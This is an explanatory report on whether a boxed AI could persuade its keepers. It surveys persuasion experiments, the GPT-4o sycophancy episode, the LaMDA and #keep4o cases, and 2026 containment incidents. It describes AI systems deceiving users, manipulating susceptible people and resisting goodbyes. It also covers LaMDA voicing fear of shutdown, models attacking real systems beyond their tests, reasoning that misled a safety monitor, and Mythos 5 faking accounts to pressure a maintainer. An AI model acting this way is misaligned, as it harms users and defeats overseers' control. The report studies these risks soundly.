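People who worry about personalised persuasion often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which seems to contradict Hackenburg's study. In the experiment, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

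Compared with people who debated a human who lacked the six facts, those who debated GPT-4 when it had them had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the facts and may have done slightly worse with them.

The 81% combines two changes, from a human to an AI and from no information to some. The effect of the facts alone is the difference between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them. Because of a calculation error, the original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a *P* value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, gave the correct value as 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease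 to a 128% increase.

The two studies' results conflict much less than their headlines do, since a modest benefit would be consistent with both. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates in each condition, too few to tell a small benefit from a large one or from none. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough people to measure a gain of less than half a point.

The numbers may also reflect a real difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not overwhelm its opponent with facts. With so little room, choosing the right argument for the person should matter more. If that is the explanation, limiting how much a boxed AI can write makes each fact about the gatekeeper more useful to it, and a team that does so ought to be stricter about what information it lets in. Nobody has tested this by varying message length and personal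 information together.

Earlier work on single messages was just as divided. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. Hackenburg and a colleague found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographic facts. They warned against reading too much into this result, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) repeated in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that later experiments might well find an advantage.

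Much of the personal information in these studies was the kind people put on forms. Psychological profiles and people's written explanations of their opinions reveal more, but no one gave a model anything comparable to the fact that the gatekeeper's father died of a disease the AI might cure. Tuxedage researched his opponent's character and moral views before he won as the AI, but one game can't show how much the research helped.

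### Training on what people respond to

A model that never sees its listener react may still have learned from the reactions of thousands of earlier listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues built such a model using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. They trained a scoring program to predict that movement from the text. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score.

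The scoring program added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models, more than five times the average gain from personal data. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training the models to imitate the most successful conversations, without the scoring program, had no detectable effect. The scoring program also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points.

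With the companies' own finished models, the scoring program added only 0.63 points on average, not much more than personal data did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies resemble one another, so the program has less to choose from. Other changes in training can matter a lot even for these models. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, but OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether people's reactions contributed to the difference.

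Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to manipulate people even when its trainers only want satisfied users. They took a small model that had already had safety training and let it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

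In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking system returned an error that they could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned it bad votes. In another, users described urges to do things such as take drugs and gave a thumbs-up to replies that supported those urges, so the model learned to encourage them.

Real users would not all vote like this, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible. The model learned to identify them from their character descriptions, even when these only hinted that a user was gullible. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual, because they rarely contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

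Suppose that fifty people watch the simulated doctor and one of them is easy to manipulate. If the team has trained the doctor on its observers' approval, the doctor might manipulate that person while the other forty-nine see nothing wrong. It would only need a sign of which observer it is dealing with, because training would already have taught it how to manipulate that person. Facts about one person could therefore be dangerous even if they add little to persuasion on average.

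Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the manipulation, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of making a booking, which is harder to spot.

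They think paid raters are safer than users, provided the model knows nothing about the rater. It can then learn what works on raters in general, but not how to exploit a particular rater's weakness. They didn't test this, but it is a good argument for keeping the people who score a boxed AI anonymous and out of its conversations. Counterfactual oracles are more restricted still, since they never learn from an answer that anyone has read.

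The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The results show what training will do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

### The flattering GPT-4o

A partial answer came six months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

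OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company's longer account gives several suspected causes. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies using several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It says the votes "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the causes. It added that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

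How the update passed OpenAI's checks is at least as relevant to keeping an AI in a box. A small number of users tried the new version before release and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery, and it gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers'. It had trained the model partly on users' approval and then counted users' approval as a reason to release it. Such a test can't catch a model that has learned to win approval. The three people watching the simulated town would make the same mistake if they bred doctors for behaviour they liked and then released one because they liked its behaviour.

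Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to get itself released. It had merely become more pleasing, and its makers took this for an improvement.

### Where the flattery comes from

Researchers studied the question again in 2026 with better data and disagreed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback from real users of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The susceptible users that Williams and colleagues had to simulate therefore seem to exist, and a company that trained on such feedback without correcting for this would reward those conversations.

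*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training on human preferences increases a model's tendency to agree with users, because flaws in people's judgements tilt the reward towards agreement. Its experiments found that the size of this tilt predicts which way a model's behaviour will drift. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

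Yang, Zehr and colleagues' *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The study measured flattery in three ways on each model, for nine comparisons in total. Preference training increased flattery in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery had appeared earlier, when the models learned from ordinary text and then from examples of good answers.

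This is strong evidence that preference training is not the main source of flattery in those models. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues did not study what happens when a company further trains an existing model on votes from a live product. It also doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues' result, since a model's average score would hardly change if it became manipulative with one user in fifty.

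Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared several possible causes of flattery, which they defined throughout as agreeing when the model should have corrected or questioned the user. In three large collections of human preferences, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often when agreement was right. Facts about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different person also increased it, so part of the effect may come from any sign of a human personality.

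A profile matters here but adds little to persuasion about politics, perhaps because agreeing with someone is different from changing their mind. A gatekeeper has reason to worry about both agreement and persuasion. She is trying to judge whether the doctor's values are good, and a doctor that knows her opinions can describe its values in terms she already accepts.

### Comparing the four leaks

General knowledge of people probably matters most. No experiment has measured it directly, because every model in these studies had read an enormous amount of human writing. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 kept about two-thirds of their persuasive effect when they wrote a message to a stranger and never saw the replies. Yang and colleagues' results also fit this view. Before any training in how to answer users, their three models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time when choosing between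 two options.

Those models had also learned about politics, economics and the rest of the world, and their most persuasive conversations were full of such facts. A doctor who knew everything about human psychology but nothing about the world outside the town might do much worse. To separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge, someone would have to train a capable model on text that leaves people out, and it is hard to imagine such text.

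If a team starts with a model trained on human writing, this leak has occurred before the experiment begins. Of the three leaks the team can still control, training on reactions looks the most serious. It gave open-weight models a larger gain than personal data did, it can produce manipulation that nobody asked for, and its effects remain after the team stops showing the model anything. Wood's rule about reactions would not prevent this if the team applied it only to live conversations. This ranking is uncertain because the gain was small for the companies' own models and the worst behaviour appeared with simulated users.

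Facts about one person come next, though their average effect on political opinions was tiny. Moore and colleagues' third experiment and the 2% of susceptible users both suggest that such facts could matter much more in particular cases, such as that of a gatekeeper. Live reactions are the hardest to rank because no study has separated their effect from that of the extra text in a conversation. Researchers could do so by giving some participants a conversation written for them and others the messages the AI wrote for somebody else.

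## People swayed by chatbots in everyday use

Researchers paid the participants in persuasion experiments to talk to an AI for a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, people decide how long to talk to a chatbot and what to tell it, and some have ended up acting on its behalf. These people had more at stake than a survey answer, but nobody controlled the conditions, so it is harder to tell how much of their behavior came from the chatbot's influence and how much from their own inclinations.

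### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

In autumn 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether LaMDA, the company's internal system for building chatbots, used discriminatory or hateful language. As Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, Lemoine talked to LaMDA about religion, noticed it writing about its rights and personhood, and decided to question it further. By the following spring, he believed it was sentient.

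Lemoine was especially affected by an exchange about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he had said seemed to turn robots into slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler is a slave. He answered that butlers get paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this as a sign that LaMDA was aware of its own needs. In another conversation, LaMDA said it had a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". In laboratory studies, much cruder objections from a robot had made people hesitate to switch it off.

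Lemoine and a collaborator presented their evidence to Google, where two senior managers looked into it and dismissed it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's conduct, and published the conversations. According to Lemoine in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), LaMDA asked for an attorney and he only made the introduction. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him. Just before he lost access, he emailed 200 colleagues, asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away, but none replied.

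This is the nearest real case to a persuaded observer. A company assigned an employee to check a model for faults, and after months of conversation he sided with the model against the company and lost his job as a result. No participant in the persuasion experiments lost anything comparable.

Lemoine himself also contributed much to the conversations. An ordained mystic Christian priest, he told Tiku that he had concluded LaMDA was a person as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) combines several sessions into one interview, and Lemoine edited some of the questions but none of LaMDA's answers.

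When Tiku, a Washington Post reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that it had told her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. If he was right, the same explanation applies to his own conversations, since he did treat it like one. LaMDA's answer to Tiku also makes it unlikely that the system was carrying out a plan to be freed, because it would then have had good reason to make the same appeal to her. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses the case as an example of inadvertent persuasion, in which a system changes someone's beliefs without its makers intending it to.

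Lemoine was an observer but not a gatekeeper, since he had no authority to release LaMDA. The people around him also disagreed. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and used to introduce Lemoine to newcomers as "Google's conscience", read a shortened version of his evidence and saw a computer program. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers outside Google overwhelmingly thought he was wrong. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the managers who dismissed the claim, had felt some of the same pull. He had written that he "felt the ground shift" during his own conversations with LaMDA.

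This modestly supports letting one person talk to an AI while others decide whether to release it. However, the arrangement doesn't stop that person from seeking outside support for the AI. Lemoine could not connect LaMDA to anything, but he could take its words to a lawyer, a politician's office and a newspaper. A persuaded observer of the simulated town could do the same for the doctor, and the gatekeeper would then face public pressure as well as the doctor's own appeals.

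Milder attachment may be common among testers. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a new voice for ChatGPT. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Some were surely being polite, but people don't usually say this to software they are checking for faults.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

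When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, and thousands of people objected. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that spring. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had named a companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back.

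Some of the anger was about how the change was imposed and had little to do with the model's character. Among the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Customers might react the same way if a company abruptly withdrew any product they relied on.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). More than 20,000 people signed a petition. Others began building their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This time, OpenAI retired the model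 despite the protests.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. These shares are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts by content. The accounts averaged about ten posts each, so this was a small and very committed group.

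The campaign still delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months and influenced the model's successors. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth, and that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By January only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Bostrom imagined an AI faking a malfunction so that its engineers would build a successor with similar goals. GPT-4o's admirers persuaded OpenAI to give later models a similar manner, but there is no sign that GPT-4o planned this.

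Mass attachment to a model can put pressure on a company without any intention on the model's part. The company trains models to please people, some users grow attached to one, and the company then loses money and goodwill if it withdraws that model. A company that retires the models nobody misses will gradually be left with the ones people can't bear to lose. This can happen even if the model has no information about the risk to it or the people defending it, because training has already shaped it to suit their tastes.

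This pressure can also work against safety measures. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy" emotional reliance. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, and the campaigners complained about this too. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional closeness can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o, but by then few people used it and the company had a replacement ready. Nobody yet knows how a company would respond if hundreds of millions of people still loved a dangerous model.

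### Companions that resist a goodbye

GPT-4o's users organised after OpenAI took the model away. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, can pressure users when they try to leave. Most earn money from subscriptions or advertising, so their owners benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three collections, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

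The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding the user back. The companions were real products but the users were simulated, although the paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells". The audit doesn't show whether the companies designed the tactics or the models learned them in training.

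In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such manipulative replies increased people's activity after they had said goodbye by up to 14 times. The ratio is so large partly because people presumably do very little after an ordinary goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. People also found the tactics manipulative and became more inclined to quit the app, especially when the companion sounded coercive or needy.

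These experiments resemble a broken resolution more than the surveys of political opinion do, because the person announces a decision and then fails to carry it out. The decision is trivial, though, and a few more messages harm nobody. Anger could also keep a gatekeeper talking. If the doctor says something outrageous as she is about to leave, she may stay to tell him off, which gives him another chance to persuade her. A fixed time limit that cuts the connection automatically would protect her better than her own intention to leave. Tarwedge, who lost to pinkgothic in an AI-box game, released the AI two minutes after the agreed finish.

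### A million and a half conversations with Claude

The cases so far come from people who complained publicly or from researchers who were looking for problems. Sharma and colleagues started instead from 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025, so they could estimate how often problems arise in ordinary use. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would leave moral judgements to the AI, or would let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

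The researchers call these dangers "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually shows only what could happen to a person. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives two of the rates as odds.

| Finding | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
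| Severe potential for handing over decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |

The last figure can exceed the one for severe potential because it also includes conversations with moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues think the two rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

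Claude contributed mainly by agreeing. In the worst conversations about false beliefs, it responded with words such as "CONFIRMED" when users said that they were prophets or that conspirators were watching them. The users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and some regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

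Users' votes favoured such conversations. The researchers also examined a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's interests, but also that many people may like to defer.

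A rate of 1 in 2,100 conversations adds up over a year of work. If the three people in the office each talked to the doctor ten times a day for 250 working days, they would have 7,500 conversations, and at the general rate someone would adopt a false belief in three or four of them. The number could be far lower for a trained team discussing medicine, or far higher for people who had grown fond of the doctor. In the Claude data, harm was much more common where users were attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

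That association does not establish cause. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to grow attached to a chatbot and to act on bad advice from anyone. Of the studies described here, only the farewell experiments assigned people at random, so only they can show that a chatbot's words changed what people did. Using Claude to judge conversations with Claude adds uncertainty, although its ratings nearly always fell within one level of a human's.

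These cases also don't show what share of people are swayed after talking to a chatbot, which is the rate that matters most to a team with a boxed AI. The Claude study counted conversations, not people, so it can't show whether a few users account for most of the harm. Google has not published how many employees talked to LaMDA for months without coming to believe it was sentient, and only people who care about an issue post under its hashtag. These people also weren't following a strict protocol. The users hadn't promised to resist anything. Lemoine had a duty of confidentiality and broke it, but nobody had limited his hours with LaMDA, rotated him off the work or warned him what to expect.

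### Handing over decisions on principle

Lemoine and GPT-4o's users wanted to protect a particular system. A gatekeeper might instead favour release on principle, before the doctor appeals to her at all. In November 2026 people at the leading AI companies argued in public about whether humans should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems. They reason that if AI proves better than people at curing disease and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are clearly safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive,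 Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Opponents see this as a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

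Outsiders disagreed about the denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with Amodei's public statements and called Axios's framing uncharitable. But he doubted that any lab had a workable alternative to a handover. Connor Williams (2026) disputed the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

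Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and a ban on delegating any task would give up real benefits, but the gatekeeper could not use the distinction to decide where to stop. Suppose she lets the doctor prescribe for real patients, then manage a hospital's supplies, then set its budget. Each of these is a task rather than government, but after enough of them the hospital may be unable to run without the doctor, and she will find it very hard to take his access away.

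Support for a handover may be fairly common among the people a company would recruit as gatekeepers. Williams cites an informal estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one. If the figure were 35%, a team of three people picked at random would have a 73% chance of including at least one supporter and a 4% chance of being all supporters, which is another reason to require unanimity before a release. However, supporting an eventual handover to a safe AI is very different from wanting to release an untested one, and someone who expects AI to hold great power might be especially careful about which AI gets it.

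Resignation could be more dangerous than enthusiasm. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and would prefer an alternative to rule by a superintelligence but sees none. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes this attitude, which he calls the industry's "silent consensus". In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. To persuade a gatekeeper who thinks this way, the doctor would only have to convince her that he is a better choice than whichever AI gets out next, not that releasing an AI is wise.

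## How far today's AI systems are kept from information about us

The three people in the office are still keeping their simulated AI contained. The companies that build the leading AI systems dropped most of the equivalent restrictions years ago, without any AI persuading them to. They trained language models on human writing because no other method had produced systems as capable. They let the public talk to the models, and more than a billion people now use AI. Many models can also search the internet and act there, because this makes them more useful.

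Language models receive information about us during training, before anyone tests them. Their training data includes the kind of writing that Chalmers thought would let an AI++ model its observers.

### Chalmers's conditions in late 2026

The table sets Chalmers's conditions, and the rule about reactions from Wood's report, beside current practice.

| Condition | Usual practice | Met? |
|---|---|---|
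| No knowledge of humans | Models learn from human writing before anyone tests them | No |
| No communication | Conversation is the main product | No |
| No hints of design | Developers tell models that they are AIs and that people test them | No |
| No sight of reactions | Models read users' replies, and developers train them on people's ratings | No |
| No exits | Developers run risky tests in closed environments, some of which have failed | Partly |
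| Release in stages | Some models go first to testers and selected partners | Partly |

The condition about design is the one developers have reversed most deliberately. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A model can't follow that instruction without knowing that tests exist. Hiding the existence of tests would achieve little anyway, because developers collect training data from the open web, which contains the debate about boxing, including Yudkowsky's rules for his games.

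Staged release is the precaution that has survived best. Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of technology partners, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*. It later released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, citing the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, the version for general release, has extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

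Each of Chalmers's stages would give the AI something new, beginning with limited communication. In current practice, the model can communicate from the start, and the stages change who may use it and what filters apply. This is a reasonable defence against users who would misuse the model, but it protects much less against a model that might mislead its makers, since they talk to it before anyone else does.

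### Access for the sake of usefulness

Vinge predicted that competition would favour unrestrained machines because they are more useful, and the same pressure affected people who test whether models are dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give models internet access in its hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this mirrored the tools a real attacker would have. A sealed test would have been safer, but it would have shown less about what an attacker could do with the model. AISI allowed the access to observe the models better, a motive that Chalmers's argument doesn't include.

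Persuasion still matters when an AI already has some access, because companies decide whether a model may also spend money, run for days without supervision or change the code that trains its successor. Each new permission is a release in the sense used here. The people making these decisions expect to grant access and look for reasons not to, unlike a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse.

Yudkowsky's games made persuasion the best-known way for an AI to escape a box, but persuasion plays a smaller part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. They argue that people would lose to a generally more capable AI as surely as they lose to the chess program Stockfish, though nobody can predict the moves. If they are right, making a gatekeeper immune to persuasion would close only one of many escape routes. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop developing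 such systems rather than build better boxes for them.

The chess analogy assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Even Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it began without its queen and rooks, and boxing an AI is an attempt to impose that kind of handicap. The analogy is weak for an AI that knows nothing about people and can send out ten bits a day, but much stronger for one that has read our books and can use the internet, because that AI already has most of what a box is meant to withhold.

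### The containment failures of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic searched its own records. It reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

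In each of the four incidents, Anthropic gave a model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The environment was in fact connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises had noticed, and the model attacked real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's case, in which the models found and exploited a flaw. No model persuaded anyone to give it access in the four incidents, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

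In July the company wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

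Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Researchers restarted its run at chosen points and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These incidents suggest that an AI is not always safer if it believes it is in a simulation. Bostrom's anthropic capture relies on this belief to make an AI behave well in case somebody is judging it. In these tests, the belief, or the claim to hold it, served as an excuse for an attack, because attacking a simulated company hurts nobody. Anthropic suggested that telling the models they *did* have internet access might have changed their behaviour.

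Chalmers's condition that there be no hints of design looks fairly sound in light of this. A doctor who believes the town is all of reality has no reason to treat its patients as less than real. If someone connected him to an actual hospital by mistake, he would presumably keep the same habits. A doctor who has learned that his patients are simulated might not. The models in Anthropic's tests knew about simulations and had been wrongly told that they were in one, which is the worst of the three cases.

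Anthropic later tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed Mythos 5, because its reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote with the monitor in mind, but its words would still have led an observer, in this case a machine, to overlook a real attack. This is a serious problem for any plan to have a language model watch a boxed AI's conversations. Another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

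In a separate incident at AISI, also involving Mythos 5, the internet connection was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

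That person was a kind of gatekeeper who could accept or reject the code, and the model tried to sway the decision by inventing other people's opinions. The model was trying to complete an exercise, not to gain its own release. But it used social pressure, unprompted, to try to get past a human who could block its goal. None of the persuasion experiments tested for this, because the researchers assigned the model the task of persuading someone.

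### Boxing as one layer

AISI responded immediately by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening internet access and monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

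A model may therefore be more tightly confined during a test than when customers use it. Developers often switch off a model's other safeguards to measure what it can do, so the confinement must also make up for the missing safeguards.

Few people now defend boxing as a complete solution, but it has credible defenders as part of one. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It adds that secure infrastructure will always be just one of several necessary layers of protection, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. AISI holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

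The argument for using several safeguards depends on their failing independently. Suppose containment, an automated monitor and the model's own restraint each fail once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. In the Mythos 5 incident, however, the reasoning that overcame the model's restraint would also have passed the monitor that reads its reasoning. Those two safeguards would have failed together, so the figure is closer to one in ten thousand. Whether the model has a network connection doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning, which is a strong argument for keeping it contained even when it seems trustworthy.

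Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published on 3 December, accepts that the laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer. But she argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had already argued that tests before release are necessary but should not be the main means of control. It recommended relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to keep a system running. For a boxed AI, repeated decisions would mean that the gatekeeper's approval expires. A doctor who had charmed the gatekeeper in March would need approval again in June, though by then the hospital might depend on him.

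### Models that suspect a test

Observing an AI works best as a safety check when the AI doesn't know it is being watched. But evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test rather than in real use, has become common in the leading models.

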